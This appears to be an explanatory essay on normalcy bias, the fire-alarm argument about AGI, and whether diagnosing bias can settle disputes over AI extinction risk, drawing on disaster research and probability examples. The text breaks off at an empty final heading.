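# Normalcy bias in arguments about existential risk and AI

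## What is normalcy bias, and how did it enter arguments about existential risk?

Normalcy bias is the tendency to disbelieve or play down warnings of a disaster because things have so far been normal. Disaster researchers use the term to explain why people so often stay where they are when they hear that a flood or fire is coming. Writers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential) use it to explain why most people give such risks so little thought. Some now apply it to warnings about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks.

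Whether people underreact to dangers unlike any they have lived through is a separate question from whether a particular danger is real. Someone can ignore a false alarm for a bad reason and still be right that there is no danger. Most of the evidence on underreaction comes from ordinary disasters, and it is more mixed than popular accounts suggest.

### Warnings and delay

Osanai (2014), in *正常化の偏見と防災情報の有効性*, an article on normalcy bias and disaster information, describes the bias as a defence against stress in which people interpret an awkward fact in whatever way lets them keep believing that all is well. Osanai gives the example of someone who finds last year's clothes too tight and concludes that they shrank in the wash. Japanese specialists have used a translation of the English term since about 1989. Sawada, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Disaster Prevention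 Weather Information and Residents' Awareness*, name normalcy bias as a significant reason why better forecasts of heavy rain have not led more people to protect themselves.

According to Osanai, only 1 to 2% of people in Japan who received landslide warnings in the preceding five years or so evacuated. *Can nudges save lives?* describes Hiroshima Prefecture, where a landslide killed 75 people in 2014 and the authorities then put great effort into teaching residents how to evacuate. The share of residents who had looked into shelters and evacuation routes rose from 13.2% in 2015 to 57.2% in 2018. When heavy rain came in 2018, 0.74% of people evacuated. Not knowing what to do cannot fully explain why people stayed, though we cannot tell from the figure how many of them would have been safer elsewhere.

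The evacuation of the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001, is an unusually well-documented case of delay. In *How to Get Out Alive*, the journalist Amanda Ripley (2005) reported on a US government study based on interviews with nearly 900 survivors. They waited six minutes on average before heading downstairs, and some waited half an hour. About 1,000 people first shut down their computers. At least 135 people who in theory had an open stairwell and time to use it never got out. Elia Zedeño, on the 73rd floor, felt the building lurch and wanted somebody to shout back that everything was fine. When a colleague screamed at her to leave, she walked in circles looking for things to take, including a book.

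Zedeño's story is a very clear example of normalcy bias. The average is harder to interpret because some of those who lingered were helping co-workers, some had disabilities, and many in the second tower were following instructions to stay put, which might have been good advice in other skyscraper fires.

### The 80% figure

Popular accounts often say that about 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, gives this number in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* and illustrates it with people who ignore tornadoes or kept shaking hands early in the Covid pandemic. Some writers cite Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias* for the figure, but that article gives about 70% and names no study.

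Gizmodo does list *Time*, which published Ripley's article, among its sources. Ripley reports that 10 to 15% of people in a disaster act quickly and well, that another 15% or fewer lose control of themselves, and that the vast majority do very little. Subtracting the first two groups leaves roughly 70%, which is probably where the figure came from. Ripley describes the passive majority as "stunned and bewildered", a phrase from the British psychologist John Leach, whose article *Why people 'freeze' in an emergency* (2004) is about victims who die despite a reasonable chance of escape. The Week's *The last word* credits Leach with a "Theory of 10-80-10", in which the stunned group makes up 80%.

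Leach's wording and proportions look much like those of the psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst, who divided people's behaviour in disasters into phases in *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* (1951). Jones, Harris and colleagues, in *Military Psychiatry and Disasters*, summarise Tyhurst's grouping: 12 to 25% of people behave effectively, 60 to 75% are dazed, and 10 to 25% are highly agitated. These percentages describe the impact period, once the earthquake or explosion has struck. Jones and colleagues discuss the time before impact separately, and describe denial there ("it cannot happen to me") but give no percentage for it.

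Leach's own research is also about impaired thinking under threat. Leach (2011), in *Survival psychology*, describes tests that found parachutists had reduced working memory shortly before a jump, and suggests this is one reason some skydivers never open the reserve when the main canopy fails. These skydivers know they are falling, so their problem is not disbelief. If the 80% does come from this line of work, it estimates how many people are dazed when disaster hits. Writers on extinction need an estimate of how many people disbelieve a warning, which the 80% does not provide.

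The figure looks high even as an estimate of how many people are dazed. The sociologists Dynes and Quarantelli (1973), in *The Family and Community Context of Individual Reactions to Disaster*, cite a survey in which at most 14% of respondents may have shown even the early signs of what psychiatrists call disaster syndrome. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* puts the share who freeze at 15%. Ripley, however, reports laboratory work by the psychologist Daniel Johnson in which about 45% of participants stopped moving or speaking for 30 seconds or more when he pressed them to perform unfamiliar tasks. *Feelings, Thoughts, and Behaviors During Disaster* describes an interview study in which only about half of 125 European survivors said they had reacted calmly and rationally, though they were recalling events that were on average four years old. The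 estimates seem to depend largely on what researchers count as being dazed and when they measure it.

### Disbelief or checking?

Researchers also disagree about whether delay is a bias at all. Dynes and Quarantelli point out that people rarely respond to a warning directly. They hear it in company, then ask relatives and neighbours about it and watch how they react. In one flood study, only 9% of households tried to check with officials. Ripley cites a 2001 study by the sociologist Thomas Drabek which found that most people facing a hurricane or flood consult four or more sources before deciding what to do. Disaster researchers call this milling. On the charitable view, someone who hears a siren and telephones his brother is testing the warning, which is sensible when many alarms are not followed by a disaster and leaving home is disruptive. Michael Lindell, a disaster researcher whom Ripley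 interviewed, calls "This can't possibly be happening to me" the most reasonable first reaction, given that most people never experience a disaster.

Gizmodo's harsher view, which PauseAI quotes with approval, is that people keep asking until somebody gives them the answer they want. People would make the same telephone call under either view, so delay alone cannot show which is right. What they do once the danger is confirmed does not cleanly settle the question either. Before Hurricane Carla in 1961, 55% of the population in the threatened coastal areas stayed in their own areas despite four days of warning. Dynes and Quarantelli do not count this as denial. They write that residents who stay typically board up houses, build levees and decide together when to take shelter.

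People sometimes delay for reasons other than doubt, and someone who turns back for a neighbour may fully believe the warning. Mawson (2005), in *Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster*, argues that people typically respond to danger by seeking out familiar people and places, because separation from them is more distressing than the danger. Some residents of Iwanuma, Japan, failed to leave before the 2011 tsunami, although the wave took 70 minutes to reach the coast there. *Risk of mortality during and after the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake*, a study of older residents of Iwanuma, found that those with stronger social ties tended to be more likely to die that day, possibly because they tried to help others.

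The psychologist Katsuya Yamori raises the most radical doubt in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias* (2009), arguing that the bias develops after an alert, as people try to make sense of what happened, and is not strong while they are facing it. Experiments on hindsight make this plausible. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should have guarded against a blocked drawbridge causing a flood. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57% thought it so likely that doing nothing was negligent. People who know that a disaster happened tend to think that others failed to see the danger, even when those others acted sensibly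 on the information they had. We don't yet know whether extinction will happen, so anyone who diagnoses normalcy bias about it has to assume an outcome.

### From flood plains to extinction

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* is an early and influential application of this psychology to extinction. His section on the subject does not mention normalcy bias and starts instead from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. For example, most people wrongly think that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because words like "rope" are easier to recall than words like "park".

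The most important evidence for Yudkowsky's argument comes from flood plains. People decline flood insurance even when subsidies bring the price far below a fair one, so the price is unlikely to be what deters them. Yudkowsky quotes the geographer Robert Kates, who wrote in 1962 that people on flood plains are "very much prisoners of their experience", meaning that the floods they remember set an upper limit on the losses they think worth worrying about. He also cites Burton and colleagues (1978), who found that dams and levees make floods rarer, but people then feel safe and take fewer precautions. The damage from each remaining flood grows so much that the average yearly damage rises. Yudkowsky infers that people do not extrapolate from small hazards to large ones, and that they may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

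This is much better evidence for this purpose than the 80% figure. It concerns people under no immediate stress who are planning for a danger that may be years away, which is roughly the situation of someone reading about AGI. Dynes and Quarantelli noticed that communities with a tradition of coping with disasters similarly have a strong tendency to play down the next one.

Extending the argument to extinction still relies on analogy, though. Yudkowsky also needs availability to make people underestimate the risk, but it can make them overestimate it instead. His own chapter cites Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), who found that people severely overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. It also cites a follow-up study, which found that these errors closely tracked what newspapers chose to report. Even a danger that nobody has experienced can be vivid. PauseAI itself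 remarks that most of what people know about existential risk comes from fiction, and films about murderous machines are easy to recall. Showing whether people underestimate or overestimate the danger of AI therefore requires separate evidence.

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that humanity cannot manage such risks by trial and error, because an error would leave nobody to learn from it. This problem does not depend on anyone's psychology. He also observed that people formed their intuitions about danger from wild animals, hostile neighbours, industrial accidents and similar threats, all of which humanity as a whole survived. The philosopher Toby Ord argues similarly in *The Precipice* (2020) that societies usually take precautions after a catastrophe has frightened them, but they can have no memory of an existential catastrophe to prompt them. He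 names the availability heuristic as one reason people neglect existential risks.

There are two claims here, one psychological and one structural. The psychological claim is that people misjudge unprecedented risks, which better reasoning could in principle correct. The structural claim is that people cannot learn about these risks from experience, however well they reason. A perfect statistician on a flood plain could estimate the size of a rare flood from the record of smaller ones and from floods on other rivers, but there is no other humanity whose extinction we could study. *Psychological Consequences of Disaster* makes a related point about nuclear war, which is that in every ordinary disaster an undamaged outside world remains to send help. People in that outside world can also learn from the disaster.

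The structural claim also has limits. Ord himself infers from humanity's survival through some two thousand centuries that the risk from natural causes such as asteroids is low. That record provides no evidence about technologies that did not exist for nearly all of it, so the structural claim applies most strongly to things like AGI.

### The argument applied to AI

These authors use the phrase "normalcy bias" less than the communities around them do. An undated post on LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, recommends *Normalcy bias* as useful to quote in the site's usual debates. PauseAI uses the phrase most directly. After examples from tornadoes and Covid, its page states that the same thing "is currently happening with AI". The page dates from around 2023 and was still online in 2026.

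Others base their case about AI on different biases. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, drafted a passage in 2018 that he later published as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*. Because many famous experiments on bias had failed to replicate, he chose effects with stronger evidence. They include the illusion of control, for which he cites a meta-analysis of 53 experiments, and optimism bias, people's belief that they are less at risk than their peers. He is more concerned with the developers of AI than with the public. He also concedes that one item on his list, insensitivity to the scale of a harm, can produce overestimates as well as underestimates.

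Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. People judge a danger largely by what they have lived through or can easily call to mind. Yudkowsky supplies this premise from the psychology of availability.
2. When they have met only smaller harms of a given kind, they treat the worst of those as a ceiling. This is the lesson that Yudkowsky draws from Kates and from Burton and colleagues.
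3. Nobody has lived through an existential catastrophe, and nobody could learn from one afterwards. Bostrom and Ord supply this premise.
4. AGI threatens a catastrophe of that kind. PauseAI asserts this, as do many others who make the argument about AI.
5. People therefore underestimate the danger from AGI, and their calm is poor evidence that the danger is small.

The conclusion has two parts, and the first can be true without the second. If people would stay calm whether or not AGI was dangerous, then their calm is little evidence either way, and a reader can accept this while rejecting the fourth premise. But whether people underestimate the danger depends on how great it is, which is what the two sides dispute. The psychology of people living on flood plains can't settle that, so the case that AGI is dangerous has to come from arguments about AGI.

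## Does the fire alarm argument hold up?

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is about people who think AGI is too far off to prepare for. They rarely say when preparation should start. Yudkowsky thinks they are waiting for an event that will make it clear to everybody that AGI is near, and he argues that no such event will come before AGI itself. Like the argument from normalcy bias, the essay relies on the psychology of emergencies, but it explains people's calm differently.

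### The 2017 essay

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works mainly by creating common knowledge, rather than by telling people there is a fire. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by walking out. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of fire, since most alarms are false, but he thinks people are readier to leave for an alarm. When there is only smoke, each person who notices it hides their worry and glances at the others, who seem calm because they are hiding theirs too, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

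On this account, people can ignore a danger without misjudging it. Someone might think a fire quite likely and stay in his chair because he dreads being the only one to get up. Yudkowsky believes that people mistake this dread for doubt about the fire. The flood-plain residents in his earlier work, by contrast, underestimated the flood. Better evidence might help them, but someone who fears embarrassment needs company or permission to act.

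He suggests a way to tell the two apart. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years and feels that this is too uncertain to act on. That person should imagine that everyone on Earth shares the estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels much easier, uncertainty about AGI was not what held them back.

Yudkowsky argues that experts can't be relied on to supply the missing signal, because they see breakthroughs late too. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky's point is that not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether the solution is fifty years off or two. He doesn't infer that "fifty years" means "soon",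 since people also said it when it was true. People outside the leading project know even less than Fermi did, and researchers tend to judge future difficulty by present tools. However, Wright and Fermi are hand-picked cases, and can show only that experts close to a breakthrough sometimes miss it.

Yudkowsky also describes a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test in which a program needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was 50 to 60%, and it rose to about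 70% within months. Neither prediction had failed when Yudkowsky wrote, but he took the silence to mean that the panel's confidence about AGI did not come from any worked-out model of progress.

The question was harder than it looks, because answering it required knowing the exact limit of what was possible. A person may have no idea how much weight a footbridge can bear and still know that it won't bear a train. Even without knowing that limit, the panel could reasonably have been sure that AGI would not arrive within two years. But the panel was talking about decades, and this defence gets weaker as the forecast gets longer.

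The last step in Yudkowsky's argument is that every sign short of AGI will be open to dispute. The first impressive feats that machines manage tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, he says, we mostly learned that a machine could play chess without any general intelligence. He thought that AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, relied on more general methods, but he accepted that anyone could argue otherwise. He concludes that "there isn't going to be a fire alarm" and that people who plan to start work later will keep putting it off.

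### Smoke and alarms in the laboratory

His main evidence for pluralistic ignorance is an experiment from *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968), in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together with no actors, someone reported it in three of eight groups (38%). Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it.

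The drop from 75% to 38% understates the effect, because any of the three students in a group could have reported the smoke. If each had acted independently and reported at the same rate as students who were alone, all three would have stayed silent in about 1.6% of groups (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), and someone would have reported the smoke in about 98%. Eight groups is a small sample, but if the true rate were 98%, five of the eight would almost never stay silent.

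The students clearly influenced one another, but it is less clear how. In *Beyond fire alarms*, her reply to Yudkowsky, Katja Grace (2021) of the research project AI Impacts quotes the original account of the interviews. The students who had not reported the smoke all said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Latané and Darley leaned towards the view that other people's calm changes how someone interprets the smoke. If that is right, the students did misjudge the danger, and Yudkowsky's contrast between embarrassment and doubt is too sharp. The interviews don't settle the question, because someone ashamed of being afraid may sincerely talk himself out of the fear.

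A later experiment tested the essay more directly by using a real alarm. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, Kinateder and Warren (2016) gave 150 people a dull picture-matching task and set off a fire alarm after ten minutes. Half were in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. Some worked alone, some beside a companion who glanced at the alarm and carried on, and some beside a companion who walked out. In the real room, 17 of 25 people went to the exit when alone, 3 of 25 did with a passive companion, and 23 of 25 did with a companion who left. The virtual room produced the same pattern, though fewer people left overall and the passive companion had a weaker effect.

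In the real room, 91% of participants recognised the sound as a fire alarm and only 20% thought it was part of the experiment, yet one unbothered companion was enough to keep nearly everyone at the task. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument that a fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave, because this alarm did not. Seeing another person leave seems to have done that much better.

Another of their results supports him. Kinateder and Warren had participants rate afterwards how much danger they had felt, and found no reliable difference between people with passive companions, active companions or none. The ratings did not predict who left either. If passive companions kept people from leaving by convincing them that there was no danger, those people should have felt safer. The difference between the groups fell only just short of statistical significance, so the evidence is weak, but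 it suggests that people can stay without having concluded that they are safe.

### Helping a stranger

Both of those experiments are about danger to oneself. Most bystander research is instead about whether people will help a stranger, when each person can hope that somebody else will do it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it can happen without embarrassment. Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, describe another 1968 experiment by Darley and Latané, in which participants in separate rooms heard over an intercom what seemed to be someone having a seizure. They could not see how anyone else was reacting, yet they were slower to get help when they believed that more people were listening.

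Yudkowsky's earlier post *Bystander Apathy* gives diffusion of responsibility as one of the two main reasons groups fail to act. The 2017 essay leaves it out, although it may fit AI well. Someone who gives up a career to work on safety makes that sacrifice alone while everybody shares the benefit, and an alarm would do little to change this.

The bystander effect is real but moderate. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies. Levine, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, cite the same analysis for the stronger claim that the effect does not hold in dangerous emergencies.

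In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, participants saw a man start to become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who were with others. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. One likely reason the presence of others mattered less in the second case is that people recognise a serious emergency more easily. If so, the finding offers limited comfort about AI, where the alleged danger is enormous but hard to see.

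Footage from street cameras is more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and each extra bystander raised the odds that somebody would. The standard for intervention was fairly low, since it included calming gestures. On average about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four stepped in, so the victim usually got help even though most bystanders did nothing.

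Whether this is reassuring about AI depends on how many people need to act. A few bystanders can break up a fight, but a few worried researchers cannot make competing companies and governments slow down, though many have published warnings. In this respect AI looks more like an evacuation, where a person who leaves saves only themselves unless others follow.

### Grace's reply

Grace agrees that people play down risks when others are watching, but she doubts that alarms solve the problem or that anyone is waiting for one. People often ignore alarms. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a participant sitting among actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also sounding. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant. An evacuation expert she quotes says diners could see the smoke and hear the alarms but thought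 they had time to finish their meals.

She thinks that when alarms do work, they work mostly for other reasons. They wake people who are asleep, they make an unbearable noise, and in schools and offices someone in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays. They also give a cautious person something to cite besides his own fear. None of these effects requires common knowledge, and many come in degrees. A worried researcher who can cite a survey or an impressive new system already risks a little less embarrassment than one who can cite only a feeling.

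She argues that concern usually grows in steps. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person says yes, a third goes to look, and the group becomes more worried or less. One of her two examples from science is damage to the ozone layer. A few researchers worried about it before the US National Academy of Sciences backed the hypothesis in 1976, and bans on the chemicals responsible followed. The other is recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms. A few scientists raised concerns about certain experiments, and although others opposed them to the end, the concern grew and led to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where researchers agreed on precautions. She doesn't know of a single moment in either case that made worry respectable.

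These examples show that people can act without an alarm, but both are successes, so we can't learn from them how often the gradual process fails. Both also required fairly little sacrifice. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals that harmed the ozone layer, and biologists could carry on with most of their work under new rules. Halting the development of a technology that companies expect to be enormously profitable would require a much larger sacrifice.

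Grace also asks whether the groups were wrong at all. Three people who each doubt that smoke means danger have more information between them than one person does, so they may be right to stay put, and people who are alone may be overreacting. The students who ignored the smoke were correct, since experiments of this kind don't put participants in real danger. This is a fair objection to calling their behaviour a bias, but it is weaker when people stay calm from watching each other, because three people copying one another have little more information than one.

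She also doubts that fear of looking frightened is the main problem. Many people would find it just as hard to leave a silent room if banknotes were falling past the window, even though nobody would think them cowardly for leaving. She suspects the cause is a general reluctance to stand out. Once a few people have left the building, conformity can also lead others to follow, and some groups come to expect their members to be afraid.

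She advises people to ask whether their friends would laugh at them for worrying about AI, and to adjust for that. She says they should not rush to act merely because no alarm will ever ring, since that would be true of every imaginary danger too. She suggests building alarms by choosing measurable thresholds in advance and getting some authority to agree on what should happen when AI crosses them. In a footnote, she admits she is more worried about AI than most people and suspects that the moment for coordinated action will come too late.

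### Public reaction from 2023 to 2026

Nine years later, parts of the essay have aged badly. Yudkowsky expected that the heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles against fretting about the destruction of all life when AGI was nearly complete. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky was not entirely wrong, since some prominent figures, such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went on dismissing such fears. But a researcher who worried about extinction could now point to some of the most eminent people in the field. The statement fits well with Grace's 2021 suggestion that a famous scientist's warning would act more like a fire alarm than any technical advance, because someone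 else takes responsibility for the judgement.

Yudkowsky also assumed that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be AGI, so conversational ability would appear too late to serve as a warning. Chatbots that impressed millions of people began appearing in late 2022, and people still disagree about how far off AGI is.

He predicted that any general panic would be unrelated to the real timing, set off by a Hollywood film, and focused on trivial dangers. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) described a surge of public attention that had a quite different origin. It followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President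 Trump, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

All this happened without an agreed sign that AGI was close. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that two leading models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. A month later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's work. Both findings could be correct, and readers can choose which to treat as evidence of how close AGI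 is.

People who agree about the danger also disagree about how to respond to it. While Coxon was resigning, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk, and he stayed. People agree that they should go outside when a fire alarm sounds, but there would be no agreed response for AI even if everybody accepted that AGI was near.

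Yudkowsky's literal prediction, that no universally accepted sign would come before AGI, has therefore held so far. It was a fairly safe prediction, because almost nothing about a disputed technology is universally accepted, and Grace could say much the same of climate change or Covid. His practical prediction was that people would not act adequately without such a sign. Events have refuted the strongest form of this, that nearly everyone would do nothing until the end, since researchers, company heads and governments all acted while the evidence was still in dispute.

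It is harder to judge whether they have moved far enough. In *Time* in March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that he had declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems because he thought the proposal was too weak. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt instead. Voluntary audits fall far short of that. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible might find the same audits excessive, and we can't determine which of them is right from the psychology of how people react to a smoke-filled room.

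## Is the appeal unfalsifiable, or a way of avoiding the argument?

Suppose an engineer argues that AGI will be safe because its makers can correct the faults in each version before they build the next, and someone replies that she is showing normalcy bias. The reply may be accurate, but it doesn't address her argument. If every further objection she makes is also treated as a sign of the bias, nothing she says could count as evidence that she doesn't have it.

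### Bulverism

In his essay collection *God in the Dock*, C. S. Lewis used the term "Bulverism" for explaining why an opponent is wrong without first showing that he is wrong. He named it after an imaginary character, Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother answered, "Oh you say that because you are a man", and the boy concluded that he never needed to refute anybody.

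Lewis was thinking mainly of Freudians, who traced beliefs to hidden complexes, and Marxists, who traced them to class interest. In his example, he has done his accounts and believes he has a lot of money in the bank. Anyone who wants to know whether this is wishful thinking has to check his sums rather than study his state of mind. His psychology is relevant only if the sums are wrong, when it may help explain the mistake. Lewis adds that either side of a dispute can explain away the other's beliefs. A critic can say that comfortable parsons promised poor workers heaven to keep them quiet, and Lewis can reply that modern people deny heaven because it would be inconvenient for them. Neither remark helps anyone decide whether Christianity is true.

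Telling the engineer that she has normalcy bias is Bulverism if it replaces an answer. But people often cite others' calm as an argument in itself. In his chapter on cognitive biases, Yudkowsky says he is sometimes asked why, if some existential risk is real, more people aren't doing something about it. That question is about psychology, so a psychological answer is fair. PauseAI's statement that normalcy bias applies to AI is harder to classify. It explains the public's calm but assumes the danger is real, so it gives readers who doubt the danger no reason to believe in it.

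Yudkowsky foresaw this misuse and closes his chapter by warning that any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will seem to them to match some psychological error. He tells readers who think an opponent is biased to start by refuting the opponent's factual errors. If there are none, he asks, "then what matters the psychology?" He suspects that people enjoy diagnosing bias because it lets them join arguments in which they have no technical expertise. In one of his examples, the writer Joel Garreau seemed to think it more mature to imagine an AI's intelligence growing slowly than extremely fast. Yudkowsky answers that the speed is a technical question that psychology can't settle.

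He thinks accusations of cognitive bias are harder to abuse than psychoanalysis, because a good one leads back to the subject. The conjunction fallacy, for example, is the mistake of thinking a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. Someone who accuses a forecaster of this naturally goes on to list the details that make the story less likely. An accusation of normalcy bias can work the same way if it names the experience that the person is relying on. The engineer may be thinking of cars and planes, which manufacturers made safer by learning from accidents. She and her critic can then discuss whether AGI would be like that, which they can't do if the critic says only that she can't imagine a disaster.

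### When the origin of a belief matters

Lewis's advice is easiest to follow when somebody can calculate the risk. Nobody can do that for AGI, and most people who have a view of the risk rely heavily on what others think, so it matters a good deal how those others formed their views.

The origin of a belief can support it. In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) gives the example of believing that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is named Owen. White's memory helps cause the belief and is also a good reason for it. But people who say "you just believe that because" usually have in mind a cause that is not a reason. An engineer who is calm because she has studied how AI companies test their systems has a reason, though perhaps not a sufficient one. If she is calm only because nothing terrible has happened to her so far, her reason is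 much weaker.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks when we may reasonably discount someone's opinion because they are biased. He rejects what he calls Dogmatic Dismissal, which is reasoning that because I am right, my equally well-informed opponent is wrong and so must be biased. He rejects this reasoning because it would let anyone dismiss everyone who disagrees with them, including people who know more than they do. Someone convinced that AGI is dangerous could use it to conclude that everyone who is calm about AGI has normalcy bias.

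A better method is to find something that tends to distort judgement and that applies to this particular person. Ballantyne borrows an example from David Christensen. The man beside you at a school music contest insists that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and you discover that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that your own is correct. Ballantyne adds that you would have less reason to discount it if the father were a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism.

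Normalcy bias fits this method badly. The supposed distorting factor, that nobody has lived through an extinction, applies to Yudkowsky as much as to the engineer. It might explain why people in general worry too little, but it can't by itself explain why some worry and others don't. To single out the calm ones, a critic would need evidence that they rely more on past experience than worried people do.

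Ballantyne also doubts that we can tell how biased we are. Psychologists have found that people see bias in others much more readily than in themselves, partly because they look for their own by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal it. In one experiment he cites, North American students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more self-interested than students who agreed with it did. Ballantyne compares us to a pilot above 10,000 feet who may be short of oxygen. Her fuel calculations will seem fine to her even if they are nonsense, so she needs an oxygen detector.

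*Bias defended*, a later paper, is more lenient. It argues that a person who really is unbiased can generally hold out against disagreement better than a biased person. That may be so, but the engineer and her critic will probably each feel that they are the unbiased one.

### How much a diagnosis can change

Philosophers call evidence "undercutting" when it removes a reason for a belief without showing that the belief is false. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees and you learn it is stuck, you lose your reason for thinking the room is warm, but you haven't learned that it is cold. Similarly, a diagnosis of normalcy bias removes a reason to be reassured by other people's calm, without showing that there is danger.

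Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some risk is real, and then notice that nearly everyone is calm about it. Suppose also that people stay calm 90% of the time when a risk is not real and 20% of the time when it is. Out of 1,000 such risks, 100 would be real, and people would be calm about 20 of those. They would also be calm about 810 of the 900 that are not real. Only 20 of the 830 risks people are calm about would be real, so their calm should lower your estimate from 10% to about 2.4%.

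Now suppose that normalcy bias keeps people calm 80% of the time even when the risk is real. They would be calm about 80 of the real risks and, as before, 810 of the others. Only about 9% of the risks they were calm about (80 out of 890) would be real, so their calm should barely change your estimate of the risk.

This can be an important correction. If other people's calm had lowered your estimate of the risk from 10% to 2.4%, learning about the bias should raise it almost fourfold, but only back towards 10%. If people were exactly as calm about real risks as about imaginary ones, you would stay at 10%. Their calm could raise your estimate above that only if they were calmer about real risks, which normalcy bias doesn't imply. Someone who began at 0.1% could fully accept that people have this bias and still end up at about 0.09%, so you would need evidence about the danger itself to persuade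 her that it is serious.

### Biases towards alarm

A sceptic can also attribute other people's worry to bias. Yudkowsky's own chapter describes a study in which professional forecasters rated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group rated the chance of both that and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A detailed story about how AI kills everyone might mislead readers in the same way.

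Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, suspect something like this. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on parables and devotes one of its three parts to a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Alarm can also bring social rewards. Grace noticed that some groups come to expect their members to be afraid, and it may be awkward to think AGI is safe if your friends and your employer think it will kill them.

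Yudkowsky points out that a vivid, detailed reassurance can be just as misleading as a vivid warning. In his example, a UN commission develops nanotechnology first and prevents its spread until somebody invents a perfect defence. The reassurance holds only if every step succeeds.

Suppose again that you start with a 10% estimate that the risk is real, and that a group of experts would sound the alarm 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Hearing the alarm should raise your estimate to about 47%. If stories and social pressure would lead them to sound it 70% of the time when there was no danger, hearing it should raise your estimate only to about 11%. The sceptic has then shown that the alarm is very weak evidence, but hasn't given you any reason to go below 10%. And if the experts explain why they are alarmed, their explanation deserves the same scrutiny as anyone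 else's.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

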